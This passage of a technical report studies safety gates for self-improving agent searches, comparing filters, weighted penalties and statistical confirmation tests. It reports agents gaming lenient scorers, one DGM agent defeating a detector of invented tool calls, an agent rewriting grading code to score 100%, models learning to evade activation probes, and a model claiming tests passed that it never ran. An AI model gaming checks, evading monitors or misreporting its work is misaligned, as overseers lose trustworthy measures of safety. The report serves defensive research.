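The quality of the editor mattered a lot. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, the search in the same follow-up never selected an unsafe version, and it cut the cost of the consent tasks by 75.8%. A good editor can apparently find savings without weakening the checks, so some of the alignment tax in the main study may reflect the limits of its three editors.

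### Separate checks on parents and deployed versions

Another experiment separated the two places where a safety test can act. It followed 72 histories, covering three editors, two kinds of authorisation problem and 12 random seeds. After the programs had passed every test for four generations, the rules changed so that permission also depended on something the programs did not usually check, such as a grant further up a chain of delegation.

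Some optimised programs cached the decision that an action was allowed and rechecked it only when the local permission changed. If someone revoked the grant further up the chain, these programs kept allowing the action. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were unsafe after such a revocation. The founder programs all remained correct because they checked the full chain of permissions each time.

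The search then continued to generation 10 with the new rules and tests. The researchers varied whether parents and deployed versions had to pass the current tests or could rely on old results. They also ran independent tests with combinations of events that were not used in the search. The first two result columns below cover the 72 final programs, and the other two cover all 432 selections after the change.

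| Test results used for parents | Test results used for deployed versions | Unsafe at the end, original suite | Unsafe at the end, independent tests | Unsafe parents | Unsafe deployed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 | 47 | 132 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 | 0 | 132 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 2 | 46 | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the parent programs did not change which programs were deployed. The search edited safe programs and produced safe ones, but unsafe programs still ranked higher on the old results used for deployment. In 123 of the 132 unsafe selections, a new candidate that passed the current tests was already available.

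Checking only the deployed versions removed every unsafe endpoint on the original suite, which included the new rules, but left two on the independent tests. Checking parents as well removed those two, but a difference of two programs is too small to show that the extra check helps. Current checks on deployment increased testing by 23% and kept average savings of 36.4%.

### When every candidate fails

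A safety gate can reject every new candidate even though the version already running is also unsafe. The search then needs a rule for what to run. The simplest rule is to keep the current version, as many searches do when no candidate is an improvement, but that leaves a version known to be unsafe in operation.

To isolate the effect of this rule, the researchers gave two searches the same unsafe program, the same two candidates and the same test results. Every option failed in 14 of these comparisons. In all 14, keeping the current version left the program unsafe, while restoring the founder fixed the problem.

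Longer runs had the same problem. In the follow-up study, the search selected an unsafe program 346 times after full testing began. Each time, the gate had correctly rejected all the options and the search had kept the old program anyway. All but one of these cases came from Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor makes this rarer. A stricter test would not have helped, because the tests had already detected these failures.

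An earlier version is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests. After the rule change in the 72 histories, 20 of the programs that had most recently passed the old tests were unsafe, and another 15 had other errors. If nothing in the archive passes, the remaining option is to pause the agent while the editor looks for a repair. The researchers created this situation in 24 histories by adding a requirement that even the founder failed. All 24 recovered within two generations. In one of them, keeping the current version meant running an unsafe program for one generation. Pausing avoided that, but the agent did no work in the meantime.

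### Scores that have gone out of date

A search with an archive can keep choosing an unsafe version because of a score that version earned under old rules. The researchers tested this with the database and controller of OpenEvolve, an open-source program search, and with the DGM's functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. They ran 48 histories and changed the permission rules after eight iterations.

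Selection by old scores still chose unsafe programs in 22 histories at iteration 100, although each history's archive contained a correct one. In one DGM history, the chosen program came from iteration 3 and scored zero under the new tests. The same archive contained correct versions from iterations 9 and 13.

The researchers also copied the 48 archives at iteration 20, updated the scores in one set of copies and continued both sets to iteration 60. With updated scores, all 48 selected programs were correct on the original suite, compared with only 7 with old scores. On the independent tests, updating reduced the number of unsafe programs from 25 to 3. The remaining failures involved combinations of events that the main tests had missed.

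A filter on admission has this weakness because it tests each version only once. One test is enough if the requirement never changes and the test is complete. Otherwise the search has to retest old versions before running them, which takes more work as the archive grows.

### Editing a version the search would not run

The 72 histories suggest that a search can keep unsafe versions as stepping stones without deploying them. When only deployed versions had to pass the current tests, the search edited from an unsafe parent 46 times, and no version it deployed failed the original suite. A designer could therefore admit any version to the archive and apply the hard constraint only to deployment.

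This doesn't show that unsafe parents are useful, because the search that excluded them also ended with 72 correct programs on the original suite. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a benefit from including them, since a correct founder was always available and most repairs took a single edit.

Starting from an unsafe version can even be a handicap. The researchers tried to repair 42 failed programs over six generations, either by editing the failed program or by editing the founder. The first method left 14 programs unsafe, and the second left one. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most one program stayed unsafe under either method. Starting from an unsafe version may therefore hinder a weaker editor more than it helps.

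An unsafe parent has to run again in the DGM, but not in these experiments, where a separate model reads and edits its code. Either way, every version has to run at least once to be tested. The authorisation programs ran in isolated processes with simulated permissions, so their unauthorised actions harmed nobody. An agent with access to real accounts would need a similar simulation, or a check that can reject its code before it runs.

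The researchers also assumed a correct founder, a correct set of tests and someone outside the loop to state the new rules. In customer service conversations, where the permissions were less artificial, they found no clear sign that evolution increased unauthorised actions. It is still uncertain how often these failures would occur in an ordinary search.

### Keeping safe and unsafe versions apart

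Evolutionary computation has a more structured way to keep unsafe stepping stones. FI-2Pop, which Kimbrough and colleagues described in 2008, maintains one population of feasible designs and another of infeasible ones. It selects the feasible designs for performance and the infeasible ones for how little they violate the constraints. Offspring join whichever population they qualify for. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019), which uses the method to generate scenes for games, describes how a design can break a constraint while improving, move to the infeasible population, and later evolve back into the feasible one.

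*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) chose FI-2Pop for fitting formulas to data partly because it needs no penalty coefficient. Feasible and infeasible candidates don't compete in FI-2Pop, so it never has to compare a gain in performance with a violation. Deb's rules don't need a coefficient either, but under them infeasible candidates may have few offspring once the search has found feasible ones, whereas FI-2Pop guarantees them some by keeping them in a separate population.

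An earlier method used two populations, one with a large penalty and one with a small penalty, and let them interbreed. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) explains that this lets the search approach the edge of the feasible region, where the best designs usually are, from both sides. It also points out that the method doesn't ensure the search reaches the right part of the edge.

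With a safety threshold of 80, A and B would be in the feasible population and C and D in the infeasible one. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version with two archives that takes parents from each in turn. C would be the preferred parent in the infeasible archive because it is closer to the threshold than D. If an edit to C added the missing 10 points of safety and lowered its task score by fewer than 25 points, the resulting agent would pass the filter and score higher than B on the task. The DGM's formula, which uses only task scores, would favour D as a parent.

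The two-archive design has drawbacks too. In a run of 80 agents, half the edits would start from versions that the search is not allowed to deploy. Selecting the infeasible population only for safety could also fill it with agents that do very little and fall just short of the threshold. None of these works tests the method on language-model agents.

Storing rejected edits is a less demanding alternative. PRECEPT keeps each rejected revision with its test results and can retry it later, alone or combined with others. In the libraries it accepted, 29 of the 96 revisions needed more than one round of testing. When Guo and colleagues removed this record in a 20-step run, the agent did no better than with the published principles it had started from.

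## How each design changes the pressure to game the check

The search can keep altering a rejected edit until it passes the safety test, and the change that gets it through may exploit a flaw in the test instead of making the agent safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search builds on edits that raise the measured safety score even when they don't improve safety. Every way of using a safety score creates some pressure to game the test, but the designs differ in where that pressure occurs.

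### What a false point is worth

At w = 0.6, the weighted sum gives A a fitness of 74.8 and C 74.0. Suppose an edit adds two points to C's measured safety without making C any safer. Each point adds 0.6 to fitness, so C rises to 75.2 and wins. Under a filter with a threshold of 80, the same edit has no effect, because raising C's safety score from 70 to 72 still leaves it below the threshold. Ten false points would bring C to the threshold, and it would then win, 25 task points ahead of B.

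The table gives the smallest whole number of false safety points that would make each candidate the winner if the other three stayed the same. "Never" means no number is enough. The shortfall penalty subtracts r task points for each safety point below 80.

| Candidate (task, safety) | Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | Filter at 80 | Shortfall penalty, r = 3 | Tchebycheff, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
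| A (40, 98) | wins already | never | never | never |
| B (55, 85) | 4 | wins already | wins already | never |
| C (80, 70) | 2 | 10 | 2 | wins already |
| D (90, 20) | 45 | 60 | 49 | 51 |

Under the weighted sum, a false safety point adds 0.6 to a candidate's fitness, as much as 1.5 task points, whether its safety score is 20 or 97. If false safety points are easier to find than real task points, the search will tend to find them. Under the filter, A and B gain nothing from a false point because they already pass. The pressure applies only to candidates below the threshold, and mostly to those just below it, which need only a small false gain to pass. It is strongest for candidates that are good at the task, since they would win if they passed.

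C needs so few false points under the weighted sum partly because w = 0.6 is close to the weight at which A and C tie. At w = 0.8, C would need 19 false points. But a search that compares many candidates will produce many near-ties. In a system like the DGM, a false gain can also help a candidate without changing the winner, because higher fitness improves the odds of becoming a parent.

The shortfall penalty falls between the two designs. Two false points are enough for C at r = 3, but it needs all ten at r = 100, so a larger penalty makes the pressure more like that under a hard threshold. Under Tchebycheff scoring, false safety points do not help A or B, because both are further behind on the task than on safety. A Pareto search can reward small false gains. For example, B dominates a candidate with a task score of 50 and a safety score of 80, but six false safety points would keep that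 candidate on the frontier.

### Small steps and large jumps

A weighted sum also rewards gaming the check in small steps. A search can gain ten false points on the check through five edits worth two points each, because every edit raises the fitness. A plain filter that discards all failures gives no credit for the first four edits, so a single edit has to produce the whole gain. One edit is less likely to do that by accident, and a large jump is easier to notice.

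In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts and tools. As a safeguard, the system holds an edit for human review if it raises the agent's score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A safety filter could likewise hold any candidate that suddenly clears the threshold by a wide margin.

In the Infinity Machine's main work, searching for solutions to research problems, agents gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. One case is relevant to Google Cloud's advice to give partial credit for near misses. In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the scorer gave credit for any result with an error below 1, so an unconfirmed result with an error of 0.072 outscored a smaller but confirmed code. Ganesan then restricted partial credit to errors below 0.01, which still gives the search some guidance but limits the credit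 a near miss can get.

In a search for planets, the scorer did not limit the credit for two kinds of weak evidence. One agent wrote in its notebook that the extra credit was there, and submitted 279 claims of those two kinds. It put its effort into whichever part of the score was easiest to raise, which is a small example of the problem with a weighted sum. Ganesan then capped the credit for both kinds.

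A cap can also remove the reward for real progress. In a chip design task, the score reached its maximum once a design used half the original energy. Both agents in the first round passed that point, so later runs could not raise the score, and one of those runs returned its starting design unchanged. A safety threshold likewise gives no reward for gains above it, whether real or false.

Much of the apparent progress came from gaming and scorer errors. In eight of the 39 runs that beat their starting point in the main campaigns, some or all of the gain came from a scorer that Ganesan later had to fix.

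### Choosing with a test and training against it

Some alignment researchers argue that checking finished models with a test is fundamentally different from training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of the models a developer produces are aligned, meaning they have the goals the developer intended, and that 90% of aligned models pass a test for misalignment while 90% of misaligned ones fail it. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps producing new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, and needs between five and six attempts on average.

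Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. The argument assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, so training will mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. Once every model passes, passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10%.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, given the assumptions, but the 10% is a prediction about what training would do and could be wrong. Even the 50% depends on a fairly good test and a reasonable supply of aligned models. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, resampling until one passes gives about a 2% chance of getting an aligned model. The 50% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all of a developer's training methods share a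 flaw, making more models with them will not help much.

The reply to this argument starts from the same rule, written in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones, so the odds after a pass are even. Training against the test will probably reduce the ratio of pass rates, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it might also produce more aligned models. If it raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with resampling even if every model passed. If it raised the share only to 30%, aligned models would still have to pass more than 2.3 times as often as misaligned ones for training to do better than resampling.

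Which effect is larger may depend on when developers apply the pressure. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding it could shape what the model becomes. A more capable model may learn only to pass the check. Cost also matters, because a developer who can afford only one large training run can't discard four or five failed ones.

The reply shows that training against a test isn't always worse than resampling, but it doesn't show that training is usually better. Which is better for a particular test depends on how many of the models that learn to pass it have actually improved.

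### When a filter becomes an objective

Resampling is more practical in a self-improvement search, because producing another candidate takes far less compute than training another model. At the pass rates above, with "safe" in place of "aligned", about 14 of 80 independent candidates would pass, and about 7 of those would be safe. But a filter works like resampling only if the editor learns nothing from the rejections, and most searches are designed so that the editor does learn from them.

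*HarnessEvolve*, for example, returns each rejected edit to the editor with a written reason. Suppose a search does this with the 82 out of 100 candidates that fail the test, 81 of which are unsafe, and the editor revises each one until it passes. If one in ten of the unsafe failures becomes safe and the rest pass but remain unsafe, about 18 of the 100 passing candidates are safe, and the designer cannot tell which. With silent rejection, only 9 safe candidates pass, but they make up 50% of those that pass. To match that share, the revisions would have to make about half of the unsafe failures safe.

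For some failures, fixing the problem seems easier than gaming the check. If an agent is rejected for writing outside its permitted folder, the simplest repair may be to restore the limit. But when the rejection comes from a judge model's low mark, the editor may find it easier to change how the agent describes its work than to improve the work.

Choosing parents by how nearly they pass has a similar effect, even if the editor never sees why a candidate failed. Deb's rules rank failing candidates by the size of their shortfall, so each false point improves a candidate's rank before the candidate reaches the threshold. A search can therefore accumulate the ten false points in stages. This weakens the case for a hard constraint somewhat, because the usual remedy for having no passing candidates restores much of the pressure that a plain filter avoids. The pressure still stops at the threshold,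 whereas under a weighted sum it continues.

Inheritance is a problem even for a filter that gives no feedback. In the example, half the candidates that pass are unsafe. If the search uses these unsafe candidates as parents and edits them lightly, most of their descendants will pass for the same wrong reason. Repeating the test on the descendants therefore adds little information, whereas testing a fresh candidate would add more. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) reports that an AI auditor flagged edits that undermined the integrity of the process in 63.1% of DGM iterations, and that some of the early flagged edits survived in the final agents.

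A gate that compares each candidate with its parent can also preserve a false gain. Suppose a parent has a true safety level of 75 but scores 80 because it gains five points by gaming the check. A candidate that doesn't game the check and is safer, with a true level and score of 78, scores two points below its parent and fails. A fixed threshold of 78 or lower would have passed it.

The pressure to game the check also never stops if the threshold keeps rising. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if it beats the best agent so far, so each accepted rewrite raises the threshold for the next. If a safety check used this rule, each decision would still be pass or fail, but the search would always be rewarded for a higher safety score, whether or not the agent was actually safer.

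### The DGM and invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues encountered gaming when they used the DGM to make agents more honest about their own work. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. For instance, it could report that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The search ran for 150 iterations and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, on the assumption that an agent that invented tool use on one task would probably do so on others. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point if its log contained no invented tool use. It could earn a second point, for using tools in every call to the model, only if it met that condition. The final score, out of 2, was the average over the three tasks.

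Agent 96 partly solved the problem and scored 1.67, the second-highest result. The edits that led to it first improved the record of tool calls, then tried several remedies, including deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but the last one defeated the detector, contrary to the instructions, and left the underlying problem unsolved.

The agents could not see the detector's code while editing themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when the code was visible, although they give no rates. Some feedback remained even with the code hidden, because each parent read the logs from its own evaluation and the search chose parents by score.

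This experiment used the detector's score as the only fitness, so agent 114 came first. It did not compare a filter with a weight, but a filter's effect would have depended on its threshold. A threshold of 1.5 would have let both agents pass, and the false perfect score would have given agent 114 no advantage. A threshold of 1.8 would have let only agent 114 pass. A stricter threshold can therefore make gaming worse if honest candidates can't reach it.

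### What the editor sees

Yu and colleagues describe a more extreme case. In one variant of Harmony Harness, the editor could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any candidate that didn't lose functionality. The variant scored 100% for combined functionality and security on its 30 tasks, up from 46.7% for the starting harness. But when Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning harness produced, they found that it was not secure.

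The harness had not altered the grader. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. The acceptance rule did not require security to improve, so the feedback probably created much of the pressure on the security score. But this variant changed both the feedback and the acceptance rule, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed the protection from the scoring files. The agent altered the grading code, and every score came out at 100%. Neither a filter nor a weight would have helped, since both would have used the same false score.

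Withholding all feedback to prevent gaming would hamper the editor, which needs to know what went wrong. *Self-Harness* (2026) gives the editor structured evidence from the agent's own runs but restricts which parts of the harness it can change. Its acceptance rule covers performance on both held-out tasks and the tasks used for editing. Pass rates improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This result shows that feedback and a strict gate can work together, but it doesn't show that they prevent gaming of a safety score, because the pass rates measured only task performance.

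Limiting the information a judge receives can also help. Harmony Harness includes a judge model that checks for edits fitted too closely to the search tasks. The judge receives the edit and the editor's diagnosis, but not the detailed record of the failure that prompted the edit. Yu and colleagues withhold that record because a judge shown a real failure can justify approving almost any edit that addresses it.

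In AIDE², the agent being rewritten sees only a public score for each task, while the search selects on private data. The outer editor does see the private grades, so it could gradually fit its edits to them, but the drop in reward hacking suggests that it didn't learn to do so in any general way. One of the final agent's changes repaired a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues also found an instruction in the final agent to prefer solutions that would hold up on data it could not see. Selecting on a score therefore doesn't always make gaming more common, especially if the score rewards results on unseen data.

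### Penalties and screening in model training

The closest direct comparison of these designs comes from reinforcement learning, where the model's parameters change instead of its harness. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on coding problems it could cheat on. They ran each experiment ten times and used two kinds of monitor to detect cheating. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, and the judge was a larger language model that read the response.

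They tried three ways of using the monitor:

- a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which resembles a weighted objective;
- a fixed penalty for any response above a threshold;
- screening, which drops flagged responses from training and resembles a filter that gives no reasons.

The larger the monitor's share of the reward, the fewer runs ended in cheating or mostly wrong answers (a correlation of −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. But stronger pressure from the monitor also taught the model to evade the probe by changing its internal activations, although this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude). With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs broke down completely, with the model giving only wrong answers while lowering its probe score.

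Screening with the probe prevented that kind of evasion entirely, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. This fits the argument about resampling, in which a silent filter lets through the cases its test already misses but doesn't train the model to find new ways to pass. Screening had no advantage when it used judges instead of probes. In one of the two other settings Wong and colleagues tried, writing short biographies, screening with a probe also did slightly worse than a penalty.

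The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than its accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern. With the 90% version, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Four judges with similar accuracy before training also performed quite differently once the model trained against them. A safety test that looks accurate on old candidates may therefore fail on candidates that the search has selected for passing it.

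Task difficulty also mattered. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended up cheating, but only 60% of runs on an easier set did. Honest success was more common on the easier set, so the model had less to gain from cheating. This is another reason to start a safety filter with a threshold that honest edits can reach.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) covers the more favourable case, in which the trainer can identify cheating reliably. It compared penalising cheating during reinforcement learning with removing all examples of cheating from the data beforehand. Both methods kept cheating below 20% and preserved real performance, and cheating stayed near zero after filtering. The choice between a penalty and a filter seems to matter much less when the check is reliable.

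These experiments are only indirect evidence about self-improvement search. A search like the DGM makes far fewer changes, so it has fewer chances to find a weakness in the test, but its editor can read the feedback and work out what the test measures.

### Separate tests for guidance and admission

A designer can keep some of the benefits of feedback by splitting the safety tests into an open set and a hidden set. The editor gets detailed results from the open tests. The filter uses the hidden tests to decide which candidates to admit, without reporting scores or reasons. The search can then rank failing candidates by how close they come to passing the open tests, while the hidden tests work more like resampling. If a candidate improves on the open tests but not on the hidden ones, it may have learned to pass the open tests without becoming safer.

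Ganesan credits a similar arrangement with keeping the Infinity Machine's results trustworthy. Agents see a public score, but on tasks with hidden data, a private score determines which results count. The scorers must also correctly score known good results and deliberately planted bad ones, and an independent reviewer looks for weaknesses. Reading the agents' notes helped too, because in two of the four cases of gaming, the agents had disclosed the loophole themselves.

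The editor can still learn a little about the hidden set from each admission decision, because it can tell that a candidate was admitted when that candidate becomes a parent. Even if the editor learns nothing, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes by luck grows with the number of candidates.

The hidden tests also need to differ in kind from the open ones. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%. These three judges used the same instructions as the first, which may explain part of the similarity. A hidden set of similar questions marked by a similar model might therefore miss much of the same gaming. A check of what the agent did, such as a log of its file changes that it can't edit, is less likely to share a judge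 model's weaknesses.

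## How errors add up when one filter judges many candidates

A filter can pass an unsafe candidate by luck, even if no edit has gamed the check. Suppose this happens with 1% of the unsafe candidates it judges. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass among n unsafe candidates is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 55% for 80 candidates and 95% for 300. Safe candidates don't count towards n, but nobody knows in advance how many candidates will be unsafe, so a cautious designer plans for all of them.

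Making false passes rarer takes less extra testing than one might expect from these figures. Suppose "unsafe" means misbehaving in at least 5% of situations, and the filter tests each candidate in randomly chosen situations and rejects any that misbehaves even once. With 90 situations, a candidate at the 5% threshold passes about 1% of the time. With 144, it passes about 0.06% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 80 such candidates passes is just under 5%. But the longer test also rejects more good candidates. A candidate that misbehaves in 0.5% of situations passes the shorter test 64% of the time and the longer one 49% of the time.

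### Testing on the same items again

This arithmetic assumes that each candidate is tested on a fresh random sample of situations. Most searches reuse the same situations because good test items are hard to make. If a candidate's flaw doesn't show up in those 90 situations, repeating the test won't reveal it. Feedback makes this worse, because the editor works from the results and its edits gradually fit those items. The 1% rate may be right for a candidate written before the sample was drawn, but not for one written after 50 rounds of feedback from it.

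*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured a similar effect on task accuracy. Small open models answered school-level maths and science questions, while another model proposed one edit to their prompt per round. The usual rule kept an edit if accuracy rose on the same 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 questions showed whether the edit had really helped. In runs with no real improvement to find, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits each run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the separate set. The most fragile agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

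PACE replaces this rule with a kind of bet. It runs the candidate and the current agent on the same questions and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and halves it whenever only the current agent is right. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The test is "anytime-valid", meaning the search can check the result after every question and stop at any point without exceeding this error limit.

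In runs with one large real improvement among many noisy edits, PACE accepted only that improvement. False improvements made up 30% to 42% of the edits that the usual rule accepted. When the available gain was smaller, about 18 points, PACE's stricter test missed some of it, averaging 14 points to the usual rule's 18.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 80 worthless candidates could produce four false acceptances on average. PACE also reuses its 40 questions, and its theorem doesn't cover the effect of earlier results on later candidates. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops guarantees for searches that keep reusing a fixed test set. In its experiments, the paper's method made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of the promotions made by other methods were false. Its final true performance was about level with the best of them. *Trustworthy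 Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) lets the designer set an allowance for reuse. A larger allowance requires stronger results from each candidate, which blocks more false improvements but also more real ones.

### An error budget for the whole search

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of error over a whole run. Their system, SGM, replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The kth confirmation test may use only part of it:

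αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds δ, however many tests the search runs.

Each change goes through four steps:

1. The search proposes candidates and screens them on development data as often as it likes.
2. It chooses one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the score and the rules of the test.
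3. It reserves αₖ, then draws fresh confirmation data and compares the two versions.
4. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for αₖ. Either way, it has spent that part of the budget.

The theorem says that if each test has at most an αₖ chance of passing a non-improving candidate, whatever happened earlier in the run, then the chance of any false acceptance is at most δ. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

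P(any false acceptance) ≤ P(false acceptance at test 1) + P(false acceptance at test 2) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The errors don't have to be independent, so the editor can use everything learned so far to write the next candidate. But each test must be valid for a candidate written that way, which is why SGM uses fresh confirmation data. Wu and colleagues also allow a fixed pool of items, as long as the search draws a new random sample from it after freezing the candidate. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

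The search must not be able to edit the evaluator, the rules for access to confirmation data, or the record of spent budget. An agent that could reset k to 1 would get another 2.5% each time.

A designer who needs a filter only at deployment can save most of this budget by screening 80 candidates on a reused test and confirming only the finalist on fresh data. If the finalist fails, the designer can use the remaining budget to test the runners-up.

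### What the extra testing achieved

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when approximating an integral. The test used seven settings and 36 functions, and a setting's score was the share of integrals it approximated within a set error tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, the search compared a new setting with the current one on eight randomly drawn functions. Screening alone adopted any setting that did better on those eight. The other methods ran up to 1,024 further comparisons after a good screening result. The table gives results from 2,000 runs at each tolerance.

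| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a non-improving change (%) | Final score (%) | Comparisons per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5 | 75.82 | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation at 5% per test | 0 | 77.68 | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM, 5% for the whole run | 0 | 77.66 | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0 | 47.22 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0 | 60.96 | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation at 5% per test | 0 | 60.96 | 859 |
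| 0.0001 | SGM, 5% for the whole run | 0 | 60.96 | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0 | 33.33 | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, SGM gained less than two points over screening alone and used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at 5% did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the benefit came from confirmation rather than from the shared budget. At the stricter tolerance, screening made no errors, so confirmation only added comparisons.

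The shared budget made more difference in a simulation with many changes that had no effect. SGM made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests at 5%. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of harmless changes. When the largest available gains were small, SGM accepted only about 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 or more for separate tests. Safety might justify losing those useful changes if a single false acceptance could do serious harm, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

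Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier with SGM. SGM accepted the first change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh data. It rejected the second, which gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 on fresh data. A search that kept every measured gain would have accepted both.

### Small permitted losses

SGM certifies gains in a declared score. If that score measures task performance, the certificate is no evidence of safety. If it measures safety, SGM will reject every useful edit that leaves safety unchanged. A safety filter instead needs to show that safety hasn't fallen by more than a margin m:

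accept only if the evidence shows that safety(candidate) > safety(reference) − m

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug trials often use one. A candidate passes only if the evidence supports it, so a short, noisy test usually ends in rejection. By contrast, PRECEPT's floor on task performance rejects a candidate only when the evidence of a loss is clear.

Such a test needs far more data than most of the searches in this report have used. Harmony Harness, for example, compared its acceptance rules on 30 tasks. Suppose the margin m is 5 points, and the candidate and the reference are equally safe but behave differently on 10% of test items. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of passing requires about 310 items for the first test in SGM's schedule and about 1,070 for the 80th. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

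As with task performance, small losses in safety can add up if the gate compares each candidate only with its parent. With a margin of 2 points, 20 accepted changes could lower a safety score from 95 to about 55 without any false passes. Biostatisticians call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic program judged on how many sick patients it detects and how many healthy ones it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them. Every loss was within the 5-point margin allowed relative to the previous version, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates.

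A gate that compared each update with the latest approved version let both measures decline. Comparing each update with every approved version controlled the decline, because a new version could then be at most one margin worse than the best so far, apart from testing errors. Comparing updates only with the original version also limits the total loss, but the search can still lose everything it has gained since. When updates alternately improved and worsened, this rule did about as badly as approving every update.

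Feng and colleagues also discuss "alpha-death", in which a budget that has to last forever leaves almost nothing for later tests. One of their remedies limits the error within a moving window of time, so budget is restored as old tests leave the window. Another adds budget for each proven improvement. Both weaken the guarantee, because errors can still add up over a long enough run.

### Gates that rarely accept anything

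Two 2026 papers apply these ideas to agent harnesses. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM. Its gate accepts an edit if the lower bound on the edit's gain is no worse than a small permitted loss. The gate compares the edited version with the current one, so bio-creep is possible in principle. It also corrects for the way an edit can change the data the agent later produces, but Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee still holds under that feedback.

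In Sengupta's test, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent stayed unchanged. It solved 36 of 52 SWE-bench tasks, although the same configuration had solved 29 in another run. Comparing two single runs could easily have made that seven-task difference look like an improvement. This supports careful testing, but the gate produced no progress. Sengupta left it out of the full system because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else.

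Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate the tasks the agent currently fails from those it gets right. Their rule requires a minimum gain on the failed tasks and caps the average size of the change on the others, so that gains and losses don't cancel out. The gain must outweigh the largest loss the cap allows, even after allowing for measurement error. As in SGM, the chances of error at each step add up to a limit for the whole run. Such a cap could help with safety, because an edit that fixes five safety scenarios and breaks five others leaves the average score unchanged but can still exceed the cap.

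The cap also limits how far the agent can improve. If every task is scored as a success or failure and the cap is 5%, the rule can't accept any candidate once the agent succeeds about 95% of the time, even with perfect measurement, because too few failures remain to offset the loss that the cap allows. A second rule, which uses the candidate's own measured losses, can accept improvements beyond that point, but confirming each gain takes more testing as the agent approaches a perfect score.

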